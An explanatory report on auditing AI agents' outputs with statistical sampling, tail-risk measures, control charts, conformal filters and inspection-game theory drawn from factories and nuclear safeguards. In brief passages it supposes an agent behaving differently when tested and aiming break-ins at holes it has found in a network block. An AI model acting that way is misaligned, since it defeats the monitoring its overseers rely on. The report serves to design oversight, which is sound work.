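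Expected shortfall also requires a scale on which the differences between scores are meaningful. In the running example, one break-in counts as much as 100 deleted files, and a different ratio would change the result. Quantiles and the share of outputs beyond a threshold depend only on the order of the scores. Abhishek and colleagues describe their scores as meaningful mainly for ranking, but average them anyway. The expected shortfall of ten of the models ranges only from 0.96 to 0.998 on one version of their scale, but from 3.5 to 8.4 on a logarithmic version.

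If a machine scores all 2,000,000 runs, the auditor can calculate any of these measures for the month without sampling error, but errors in the scores can still make the result wrong.

### Fitting a curve to the highest scores

An auditor who has seen many fairly bad runs but no terrible ones may want to extrapolate. The usual method is to choose a high threshold u and fit a *generalised Pareto distribution* to the amounts by which scores exceed it. If S is a run's score, the chance that it exceeds u by more than y, given that it exceeds u at all, is approximately

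P(S > u + y | S > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how far scores typically exceed the threshold. The shape ξ describes how quickly the worst scores become rare. If ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). If ξ is positive, very high scores are more common, and if ξ is negative, scores have a fixed maximum.

Hydrologists use this method for floods, with the height of a dam or levee as the threshold (Ghosh and Resnick, *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots*, 2009). *Extended Generalised Pareto Models for Tail Estimation* (2011) discusses applying it to signs of liver damage in drug trials, and *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) checks a similar model against the costs of fighting 6,599 wildfires.

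Suppose 5% of an agent's runs score above 50, and σ is 10. If ξ is 0, the share above 100 is 0.05 × e^(−5), or about 1 in 3,000. If ξ is 0.2, the share is about 1 in 640. With 3,000 reviews, the auditor has about 150 scores above 50 to fit the curve to. If ξ is really 0, the 95% margin on the share above 100 is roughly a factor of four in either direction. Counting the runs above 100 would be much less precise, since finding one among the 3,000 is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 540 to 1 in 118,000. But the fit is only more precise if scores higher than those the auditor has seen follow the same curve.

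If the threshold is too low, the formula doesn't apply, and if it is too high, few scores remain and the estimates become erratic. The usual advice is to choose the lowest threshold above which the estimates are stable. Analysts also draw a *mean excess plot*, which shows the average amount by which scores above each possible threshold exceed it. The plot should be roughly a straight line if the model fits. It is of little use when the tail is very heavy, so the wildfire paper proposes an alternative.

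Zhou tested the method on language models. Four open models each completed 30,000 prompts, and a program called Detoxify scored the toxicity of the results from 0 to 1. The question was whether ξ could distinguish models that had similar averages and expected shortfalls. To detect a difference of Δ between two values of ξ, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, the number of scores above the threshold in each group must be at least about

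15.7 × (1 + ξ)² / Δ²

For a difference of 0.1 near ξ = 0, this is 1,570 scores, or 31,400 prompts if 5% exceed the threshold.

Zhou found three false results that a less careful researcher could have published. First, in a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise ξ by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Second, the toxicity scores seemed to have very heavy tails, with ξ around 0.9 to 1.2, because many scores piled up just below the maximum of 1. After Zhou converted them to a scale without a maximum, ξ was between about −0.2 and 0. Third, one pair of models differed clearly at one of five thresholds, but the estimates changed too much at neighbouring thresholds for the difference to be credible.

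ξ added nothing to the simpler measures. This is weak evidence that it never would, because only one pair of models was similar enough to compare, and the measured difference between them was just below the minimum Zhou had decided to count.

The scores may be a bigger problem. Detoxify gave 0.996 to a fictional killer's threat, 0.995 to a football fan's rant and 0.998 to an argument between passengers. These are all close to the maximum score of 1, so a curve fitted to such scores describes the upper limit of the scale and can't show how harmful the worst text is.

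Jones and colleagues based their forecasts to deployment scale on closely related theory. Like those forecasts, this method can't predict severe failures that have a different cause from the milder ones. For example, a curve fitted to system B's ordinary scores would not predict the run that scores 100.

### Control charts for the tail

The auditor can track the tail over time by counting the runs each week that score above a fixed threshold. If 1% of runs exceeded it in the baseline period and the auditor reviews 700 runs a week, about seven should exceed it each week. An alarm set at 15 or more would then go off falsely about once every three and a half years. The auditor can instead use a *quantile chart*, which plots the 15th-highest score each week, and raise an alarm when that score is above the threshold. Both methods raise alarms in exactly the same weeks.

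Such a chart works well if serious failures come with many near misses. If the share above the threshold doubles, the chart raises an alarm after about 16 days on average. But if only serious failures become more common, even a fivefold increase raises the share from just 1% to 1.4%, and the alarm takes about three months. A weekly chart that counts serious failures directly, with a similar false-alarm rate, detects the same increase in 15 days.

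A chart can also plot each week's highest score. To keep the same false-alarm rate, its limit has to be a score that only about 1 run in 120,000 exceeds. A few thousand baseline scores are too few to locate that limit directly, so the auditor has to estimate it from a fitted curve, which adds uncertainty.

*Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) cites several other charts that respond to any change in the distribution and assume nothing about its shape. Most of the data come from ordinary runs, though, so a change confined to the worst 0.1% would barely affect these charts. Zamzmi and colleagues charted a medical model's inputs, but nobody seems to have published a test of quantile or highest-score charts on a language model's outputs.

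### Conformal tail-risk control

The methods so far measure the tail. *Conformal risk control* tries to limit it, by using cases that people have already graded to set a cut-off for a filter. Chen and colleagues applied this to the expected shortfall of a language model's answers:

1. Draw prompts at random from the population of interest, and have the model write several answers to each.
2. Have people score the harm in every answer, and have a cheap program score it too.
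3. For each possible cut-off λ on the program's scores, discard the answers above it. Record the worst human score among the remaining answers to each prompt.
4. Calculate the expected shortfall of these worst scores, and add a margin for sampling error. Choose the highest λ at which the result stays below the target, as it must also do at every lower λ.

In use, the model gives only answers that the program scores below λ. If an answer scores too high, the model tries again or declines to reply.

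The guarantee is that the expected shortfall will be below the target with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. It holds regardless of how well the program agrees with people, but if they agree poorly, the model has to discard more answers. Although the paper refers to finite samples, its theorem for this method proves the guarantee only as the number of graded prompts grows without limit.

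The experiments used Llama 2 7B's answers to 10,000 prompts, with 60% of the prompts used to set the cut-off and the rest for testing. The measured expected shortfall stayed below the target for the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of prompts. Two older methods also met the targets but discarded more answers. The experiments used Detoxify in place of human graders, and a deliberately biased version of Detoxify in place of the cheap program.

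With fewer graded cases, the guarantee can fail. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with 200 cases on medical images, photographs and emotion labels. The method should have met its target for the worst 20% at least 90% of the time, but it met it only about 84% of the time. The paper's own method met the target 93% to 96% of the time. It sorts the graded scores. A new score is equally likely to fall into any of the gaps between them, and the method treats it as if it were at the top of its gap. The highest gap runs up to the maximum possible score, so with 200 graded cases, the only bound the method could give for the worst 1 in 1,000 outputs is that maximum.

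Yeh and colleagues also give a finite-sample guarantee that limits the expected shortfall of the next case. They add one imaginary case with the maximum loss to the graded cases. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1 and the target is 0.1. Even if every graded case has a loss of 0, the method needs about 100 cases to certify the worst 10%, and about 10,000 to certify the worst 1 in 1,000. They tested the method on tumour images and battery storage, not on language models.

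#### When use changes

All these guarantees assume that future prompts come from the same population as the graded ones. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a paper on language models' calls to outside tools, shows that when they don't, the average loss can exceed its limit by at most the total variation distance between the old and new populations, for losses between 0 and 1. If 2% of calls are replaced by a new kind, this distance is at most 0.02. That hardly matters if the limit is 10%, but it is twenty times a limit of 0.1%. Expected shortfall is even more sensitive to such changes. Replacing 1 call in 1,000 with one that has the maximum loss raises the average of the worst 1 in 1,000 to the maximum.

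The same paper warns against relying on an overall limit for a small group. If one role makes up 2% of calls, an overall limit of 1% allows up to half of that role's calls to fail.

One remedy is to give more weight to graded cases that resemble the new use, as in importance sampling. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that large weights may require more graded cases, and that capping the weights generally biases the result. Weighting cannot make up for a kind of prompt missing from the graded cases. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) adds that some changes cannot be detected without new labels, so an auditor must keep grading new cases.

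Another remedy is to keep moving the cut-off. In *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the filter becomes stricter after a harmful answer and gradually relaxes after harmless ones. If R is the latest answer's harm and c is a running estimate of the quantile at level β, the update is

new λ = old λ − γ × [c + max(R − c, 0)/(1 − β) − target]

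where γ sets the size of each step. The guarantee holds for any sequence of prompts, even one that an attacker chooses. In tests with Llama 3.2-3B, the expected shortfall of the worst 15% stayed close to the target of 0.1 while the researchers made the answers increasingly toxic. A fixed cut-off, set on the first 1,000 cases, was far too strict. The method also managed a simulated portfolio of shares and government bonds through the market crises of 1991 to 2025.

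This guarantee applies to the long-run record, and the filter reacts only after someone has measured the harm. The guarantee also tightens slowly for rare failures. By the paper's formula, the permitted overshoot falls to about 0.1 after some 19,000 answers for the worst 15%, but only after about 6 trillion for the worst 1 in 1,000. The filter may do much better in practice, but an auditor can't rely on it to prevent a first break-in.

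### Which checks people have tried on AI outputs

The table shows how far into the tail the published tests went. In the running example, serious failures make up about the worst 0.1% of runs.

| Check | Trial on AI outputs | Part of the tail tested |
|---|---|---|
| Score-based acceptance plan | Apparently none | None |
| Share beyond a threshold | Eshra and colleagues, length of answers | About 1 in 4,300 |
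| Expected shortfall | Abhishek and colleagues, 11 language models | Worst 5% |
| Generalised Pareto fit | Zhou, toxicity of four language models | Highest 1% to 5% |
| Quantile or highest-score chart | Apparently none | None |
| Conformal control, fixed cut-off | Chen and colleagues, simulated human scores | Worst 10% |
| Conformal control, moving cut-off | Chen and colleagues, simulated human scores | Worst 10% |
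| Conformal control, finite-sample guarantee | Shi and colleagues, image and emotion labels | Worst 20% |

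## When factory sampling methods work for AI

Shewhart, Dodge and Romig designed their methods for factories, where an inspector could usually count on several conditions. The process ran steadily, and each batch came from the same machines and materials. Most flaws in one piece were unrelated to flaws in the next. The goods stayed in the warehouse until the inspector had judged them, the buyer could accept a few bad ones, and the workers made them the same way whether or not anyone checked. AI systems often break these conditions. When they do, a sample usually still supports some conclusions but not others.

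### A stable process

An auditor can estimate how many runs failed in a finished log even if the process was unstable, but predicting future failures requires a stable process. SAS's *Types of Sampling Plans*, part of the manual for a statistics program, distinguishes sampling to judge a single batch from sampling to judge the process behind a series of batches. If the auditor draws 3,000 runs at random from October's log, the estimate for October is valid even if the agent changed every day. It applies to November only if the agent and its work stay the same. Similarly, the American statistician W. Edwards Deming wrote in *Statistical Control of Quality in Japan* (1969) that a manufacturer can calculate what a process can do only after bringing it under control.

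A simple check is to split the month's sample by week. With 750 reviews a week, the auditor expects seven or eight minor failures and would probably notice if their rate tripled. A week's sample contains less than one serious failure on average, so the auditor could easily miss a tripling of that rate. If the weeks differ, the auditor should limit the conclusion to the month sampled and rely on a control chart to catch later changes.

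Acceptance sampling would be pointless, though, if the failure rate were perfectly stable. Hald (1978) points out in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes* that if a process always ran at its normal failure rate, the producer should accept every batch without inspection. Under the earlier plan, the auditor reads 125 recordings from a batch of 3,000 and allows up to three failures. If every recording has the same 1% chance of failure, the 2,875 unread ones contain about 29 failures on average, whether the batch passes or not. The auditor would reject 4% of the batches only because of bad luck in the sample.

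Sampling is worthwhile when a process is mostly steady but sometimes goes wrong. If one batch in ten had a failure rate of 5%, the same plan would reject 88% of those batches, so they would make up about 1.4% of accepted batches instead of 10%. Developers change AI agents more often than factories change their machines, so there may be more bad batches to catch.

### What counts as one batch

The auditor gives one verdict on the whole batch, so a bad part can pass along with a good one. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 recordings in a batch were made with a faulty new tool, and 60 of those 300 are failures, compared with only 15 of the other 2,700. The overall failure rate is 2.5%, and the plan would pass the batch 62% of the time. If the auditor judged the 300 separately, they would reject them more than 99.9% of the time, even with a sample of 50 and one failure allowed.

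The auditor can decide in advance what to do when an agent's model version, system prompt (its standing instructions), tools or users change.

| Change | Start a new batch? | What to do with earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Yes | Use them to decide where to look, but leave them out of the new failure rate |
| New system prompt | Yes | The same |
| New or altered tool | For runs that can use the tool | Keep the results for runs that can't |
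| Different mix of the same users and tasks | No | Reweight each group's results to the new mix |
| New kind of user or task | For those runs | Keep the results for the existing kinds |
| New definition of failure, or new grader | No | Grade the old sample again before comparing |

A change in the mix of runs can greatly change the overall failure rate, even if the agent stays the same. In the running example, runs with permission to delete files make up 5% of the log and fail seriously 1.5% of the time, while the others do so about 0.026% of the time. If the first group grew to 10% of the log, the overall rate would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 575. An auditor who kept separate results for the two groups could predict this without reading another run.

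New model versions are harder to handle because the auditor can't easily tell whether a new version behaves much like the old one. The auditor would have to read about 18,500 runs from each version to have an 80% chance of noticing that serious failures had doubled from 1 to 2 in 1,000.

The same difficulty arises with conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that evidence from an earlier product applies to a new one only if the two are very similar, and that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between programs. A repair raises the same problem because it can introduce a fault worse than the one it removed. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

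A developer's good record is only weak evidence that its next version will meet a standard. Suppose every version has the same unknown chance of meeting the standard, and the first n have all met it. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who started with no opinion about that chance should give the next version a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting it too. After nine good versions, the tenth still has a 1 in 11 chance of falling short.

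Treating each version as a separate batch requires more reviews. If the company uses four versions equally often in a month, the 3,000 reviews provide only 750 for each. A sample with no failures then gives an upper bound of about 1 in 250 on each version's failure rate, instead of 1 in 1,000. The auditor can still report the tighter bound for the month as a whole, but not for the version customers are using now.

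*Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) shows why the separation is worthwhile. The study looked for a statistical shift in the outputs of Claude models, and set the rules for each model's verdict before collecting any data. When the researchers repeated the test in November 2026, they found no shift in Haiku 4.5 and got an inconclusive result for Sonnet 5. In additional exploratory tests, Sonnet 5.5 met the rule for detecting a shift and Haiku 5.5 was inconclusive, so no single verdict on "Claude" would have fitted all four models.

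Auditors may not hear about every change, especially if the company rents its model from a supplier that updates it without notice. Sending the same few hundred prompts every day and comparing the answers would reveal the larger changes.

### Failures with a shared cause

Every run of an agent uses the same model, so a weakness in the model can affect thousands of runs at once. A changed web page or a faulty tool can do the same.

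This doesn't spoil an estimate for a finished log if the auditor draws single runs at random. (If the auditor draws whole sessions, the design effect matters.) But it can badly mislead an auditor who uses one log to predict the next. Suppose the 20 catastrophic runs a month are unrelated accidents. Most months would then have between 12 and 29, and a month with none would be almost impossible. Suppose instead that they all come from one rare situation, which arises in one month out of ten and causes 200 catastrophic runs. The long-run average is the same, but nine months in ten have none.

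In the second case, an auditor who read every run for three months would have a 73% chance of finding no failures. Six million clean runs would be no stronger evidence than three clean months. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in ten months have failures, the auditor would need 29 clean months in a row.

Three serious failures in a sample are too few to show whether they are related. Reviewers can check with little extra work by reading 20 other runs from the same customer and day as each failure. If failures were unrelated and occurred in 1 in 1,000 runs, those 20 would include another failure only about 2% of the time, so finding one strongly suggests a shared cause. The auditor should then report the number of separate causes as well as the number of failing runs, and avoid forecasts that treat the runs as independent.

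An advantage of shared causes is that one repair can prevent many failures. When a company repairs a faulty tool, it fixes every later run that uses the tool, whereas a factory that replaces a cracked lamp fixes only that lamp.

### Holding a batch until the auditor has judged it

In Dodge and Romig's plans, the inspector judges the goods before the buyer receives them. Training documents and labels fit this pattern well because a developer can hold a delivery until the auditor has read a sample, then use the delivery, clean it or send it back. Checking before training matters because deleting a document from a dataset doesn't remove its effect on a model that has already trained on it.

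Reinforcement-learning episodes are hard to hold back for inspection because training usually continues from them soon after the model produces them. The developer can instead hold back the checkpoint trained on them. If the auditor rejects a set of episodes, the developer returns to the last checkpoint before them and trains again without them. The developer can also hold back a new version of an agent until the auditor has judged its answers to generated tests.

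By the time an auditor judges a log of customers' work, most of the runs in it have already had their effects, and rejecting the batch can't undo them. In the running example, if the auditor takes two weeks to judge a month's log, the agent will produce about 930 more serious failures in that time. Old logs are still worth reviewing, because rejecting a batch can lead the company to withdraw the agent and look for the cause. But the company shouldn't count on the review to protect the customers whose work is in the batch.

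The company can find out which outputs it can hold by measuring how long each kind of action takes to become irreversible and comparing that with how long a review takes. It can often extend the time before an action becomes irreversible. If deleted files stay in a recycling bin for 30 days and the auditor judges each day's runs within a week, the company can restore customers' files when the auditor rejects a batch. It can also hold code changes for review before they enter the product. A break-in to an outside system becomes irreversible within seconds, so the company has to block it while the agent is running.

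### The cost of a missed failure

Anyone who uses a sample accepts that some failures will get through. To decide whether that is reasonable, Hald uses the *break-even quality*, the failure rate at which accepting items costs as much as rejecting them. In the simplest case, it is the cost of rejecting an item divided by the cost of accepting a defective one.

Suppose that a person reads each rejected run before it takes effect, at a cost of $10 per run, and recognises every failure. The $10 figure and the failure costs in the next table are invented.

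| Kind of failure | Cost of one failure | Break-even rate | Actual rate | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | $5 | None, as a review costs more than a failure | 1 in 100 | Read nothing |
| Serious | $2,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,000 | Read nothing |
| Catastrophic | $5 million | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Read everything |

Reading all 2,000,000 runs would cost $20 million and prevent $100 million in damage from break-ins. If the failure rate is known and steady, the cheapest choice is always to read everything or nothing, a rule Deming derived for factories. Sampling makes sense when the rate is unknown or might suddenly rise, and when some missed failures are tolerable.

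The company can test the last point by writing down the number of failures it would accept. Someone might sign a statement that 20,000 minor failures a month are acceptable, but probably not one that allows 20 break-ins. As with the soldier's ammunition in Quality Digest, an average that is acceptable to the buyer does little to help the person who gets the bad item. If nobody will sign, the company needs an automated check of every run, or a barrier that prevents the harm even when the agent fails.

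Littlewood and Strigini give an example of a barrier from nuclear power. British guidelines told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants that needed a lower risk had to have separate safety mechanisms. Suppose the company in the running example adds a network block that stops 999 of every 1,000 attempted break-ins. If the block's failures are independent of the agent's, a break-in will succeed about once in 50 months instead of 20 times a month. A program can test the block with 3,000 attempts in an afternoon. But the failures aren't independent if the agent attempts break-ins precisely where it has found a hole in the block, as it may. Littlewood and Strigini report a similar problem with backup programs, which tend to fail on the same difficult inputs even when separate teams wrote them.

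### Producers who respond to inspection

A lamp doesn't change when an inspector approaches, but a company might edit its logs or be more careful in the week before an audit. A model may also behave differently when someone is testing it. Even an honest developer can weaken an audit by training the next version on everything the auditor found, because the kinds of failure the auditor can recognise may then decline faster than the rest.

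Mathematicians use inspection games to study deliberate evasion. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject to work on arms control in the 1960s and treats inspection as a statistical test with an opponent. The party being inspected chooses the failure rate after considering the chance of getting caught, whereas an ordinary sampling plan takes that rate as given.

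*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) starts with ticket inspectors in Munich. If the fare is €3 and the fine is €60, passengers gain nothing on average by dodging the fare if inspectors check at least 5% of them, because 5% of €60 is €3. Munich's actual figures roughly satisfied this rule, but the fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors, partly because habitual dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time.

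For a treaty or an audit, let d be what the inspected party gains by cheating successfully, b what it loses if caught, and β the chance that the inspector misses the cheating. Cheating then brings in βd − (1 − β)b on average, which is less than zero if

β < 1 / (1 + d/b)

So the inspector can deter cheating without being almost certain of catching it. A detection chance just above 20% is enough if the penalty is four times the gain, but it has to be above 90% if the gain is nine times the penalty.

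#### Sample sizes from nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, uses the sample-size formula given earlier for a finite log, where D was the number of failures. In the agency's safeguards glossary, IAEA (2022), D is the smallest number of items a country would have to falsify to divert the amount of material the inspectors are worried about, not an estimate of how many items are defective.

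An auditor can choose D for an AI log in the same way. Suppose the company promised no more than 1,000 serious failures a month but had 2,000. To hide the excess, it must falsify at least 1,000 records. The auditor picks runs at random and compares each one's record with evidence that the company doesn't control, such as the customer's storage records. The table uses the agency's three usual levels of detection.

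| Chance of detection | Deters cheating if the gain is less than | Runs to check out of 2,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | A quarter of the penalty | 447 |
| 50% | The penalty | 1,386 |
| 90% | Nine times the penalty | 4,600 |

The first two are within the budget of 3,000. Larger penalties would therefore save the auditor a lot of reading, but a regulator has to be willing to impose them.

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every falsified record. The IAEA separates the chance of selecting a defective item from the chance of identifying it, and distinguishes items missing nearly all their material from those missing only a small fraction. In a log, a deleted run is easier to spot than a run with a single command removed. If the auditor recognises only half the falsified records, the required sample size roughly doubles.

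The timing of inspections matters as much as their number. The IAEA carries out some inspections without notice and others at short notice on random dates. At plants that make nuclear fuel, operators submit their records to a "mailbox" in near real time, so they commit to them before they know whether inspectors will come. A daily fingerprint of an AI company's log would serve the same purpose, as it does in audits of training runs. The IAEA also sometimes inspects several sites at once, in case they lend each other material to cover a shortage. An auditor could sample all of an AI company's regions on the same day, so that the company can't tighten its safeguards in one region at a time.

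Auditors should publish the number of checks and the standard of proof, but keep the choice of runs secret until the records are final. Publishing these rules can encourage compliance. Avenhaus considers inspectors who sometimes raise false alarms, which harm both sides. If the inspector decides in private whether to inspect, there is no stable outcome in which the other side always complies. If the inspector always inspects and credibly announces how strict the test will be, compliance can be the best response. Honest companies benefit too, because certifying legal behaviour is as important as detecting violations, as Avenhaus and Canty (1996) point out in *Attributes Sampling*.

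To test whether a company behaves differently when it expects an audit, the auditor can compare the failure rates in announced and surprise audits. If the rate is much lower in the announced audits, only the surprise ones should count.

### The case for using factory plans

For most companies, the alternative to a flawed factory sampling plan is reading whatever catches someone's eye, not a perfect audit. According to tianpan.co, managers who rely on whatever gets noticed can't tell whether they are reviewing enough, because nobody knows what share of failures gets through. With an acceptance sampling plan, the company can state its chances of accepting a bad batch and of rejecting a good one, and work out what it would cost to reduce them, which makes the budget easier to defend.

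A fixed share, such as 10% of everything, is simple to explain but assigns too few reviews to small sets of outputs and too many to large ones. A batch of 50 gets 5 reviews, while the month's log gets 200,000. At a failure rate of 5%, the 5 reviews have a 77% chance of finding no failures. A fixed share also comes with no rule about what to do after a failure. Under tianpan.co's proposal, people read the rest of a rejected batch and check the same workflow's recent output.

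*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes a task that suits these methods. A provider wants to certify that the share of responses violating a safety policy is below a set limit. An AI scores the responses, and people check some of them. The paper notes that a better AI judge doesn't remove the statistical problem, so the provider still needs a rule with stated risks of error.

Hald thought a producer should set those risks from the batch size and the costs of wrong decisions, and should fix two failure rates and two risks by convention only as a last resort. This is a good reason to treat the customary 5% and 10% as a starting point. But a conventional risk that everyone can see is easier to correct than one nobody has calculated.

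### Deming's objection

Deming accepted the mathematics of sampling but thought companies used it for the wrong purpose. The third of his 14 points for management, quoted in Curious Cat's *Cease Dependence on Inspection*, begins "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality." A company that inspects its goods and discards the bad ones has paid both to make them and to find them. Deming wanted companies to improve the process so that it produced fewer bad goods. The textbook introduction *Acceptance Sampling* likewise says that acceptance sampling can't replace monitoring and control of the process.

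The running example supports him. A random sample of 3,000 runs finds about three serious failures a month. If making the agent ask before deleting files halved serious failures, it would prevent 1,000 of them. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) applies a similar idea to a company's support assistant. The developers write down what counts as acceptable before they build anything, instead of adjusting the prompt until a few examples look good.

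But factories that took Deming's advice still use inspection. *Deming's Point 3 of 14* (2012) notes that car makers test every engine. In his 1969 text, Deming himself listed acceptance sampling, "where appropriate", among the uses of statistics. Preventing a failure also requires knowing its cause, and developers can't find a model's weaknesses by examining its parameters the way an engineer can find a worn tool by measuring it. They often learn about a weakness only when someone finds a failure in a log, and they need another sample to check whether the repair worked.

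Deming's advice is also for people who control the process. An outside auditor can't redesign the agent, so most of an auditor's job is inspection. For the developer, Deming seems right that a review budget is best spent on finding causes, while reading enough random samples to tell whether the failure rate is falling.

### Proving very low failure rates

A more basic objection is that some failure rates are too low to prove by testing. Two 1993 papers made this argument about software for aircraft and other systems that lives depend on.

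*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers a flight-control program that is allowed a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that limit, the program would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Seeing a single failure would take over a million years on average when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

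Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking what a clean record should lead people to expect. If a program has run for a time t without failing, and the observer had no opinion about it beforehand, the chance that it survives a further time s is

t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. Someone who wants a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion, or have strong reasons for confidence that don't come from the test.

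Repairing faults as they cause failures doesn't solve this problem. Common faults appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Agent runs are an easier case in one respect. The catastrophic rate in the running example is 1 in 100,000 per run, and the company needs less than five days to accumulate the 300,000 runs that would rule out a higher rate. Butler and Finelli calculate that, in a similar case, a program that handles one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each could be tested to their standard in 16 days. They exclude such programs because they were writing about real-time control, where ten inputs a second is normal.

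However, someone also has to decide whether each run was a failure, and reading that many would take one person decades. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that cheap computing had made far longer tests feasible for ordinary software. Doubts then shifted to whether people could trust the test equipment and the program that judged the results. For AI, the program that judges results is the automated grader, and its errors limit what a large test can prove.

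The other obstacle is that the model changes. Butler and Finelli assume a constant chance of failure and warn that a changing one would require even more testing. If the company replaces its model every month, no version completes more than 2,000,000 runs. Even if a perfect grader read all of them and found no break-ins, the formula above would give only even odds that the same version's next 2,000,000 runs would also have none, and by then the company would be using a different version.

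Littlewood and Strigini describe and reject two opposite conclusions that people have drawn from this argument. Some engineers think that nobody should attach probabilities to design faults. Others say that regulators are right to certify software by checking that its developers followed good practice, because testing can't prove such low rates. Littlewood and Strigini never proposed a fixed limit, and they say the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. If a calculation shows little reason for confidence before a system goes into use, they consider that result useful, because people can then decide openly whether to accept the risk.

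Expert judgement can add to the evidence from tests, but even a small remaining doubt matters a great deal. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) studies how to reason cautiously from an expert's stated confidence. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that an agent's catastrophic failure rate is no more than 1 in 100,000, and says nothing about the other 1%. In the worst case, there is a 1% chance that the agent fails on every run, so the chance of a failure on the next run could be as high as about 1 in 100. To make a stronger claim, the expert would have to say how bad the agent could be if the first judgement is wrong. A limit on the agent's permissions might provide that answer, and an auditor can check it directly.

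### Which records meet the conditions

Sampling plans transfer best to tests that the auditor generates and to training data that nobody has used yet.

| Condition | Output logs | Generated tests | Training records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable process | Often fails, but estimates for the past month remain valid | Holds while the model and settings stay fixed | Not needed to judge a finished dataset |
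| One set of conditions | Holds only within one version, system prompt and set of tools | Holds, because the auditor sets the conditions | Holds only within one source or training environment |
| No shared cause of failure | Often fails, which mainly weakens forecasts | Fails if a few templates supply most of the prompts | Often fails, through copied documents or a flawed environment |
| Held back until judged | Usually fails, unless the action is delayed or reversible | Holds if the release waits for the result | Holds for unused documents and labels; for episodes, the developer can hold the checkpoint |
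| Tolerable cost of a missed failure | Holds for minor failures, perhaps for serious ones, not for break-ins | Depends on the harm the released model could do | Holds for ordinary label errors, not for poisoned documents |
| Producer doesn't respond to inspection | Fails if the company can edit logs or predict the selection | Fails if the developer knows the tests in advance | Fails if an attacker or developer can adapt to the checks |
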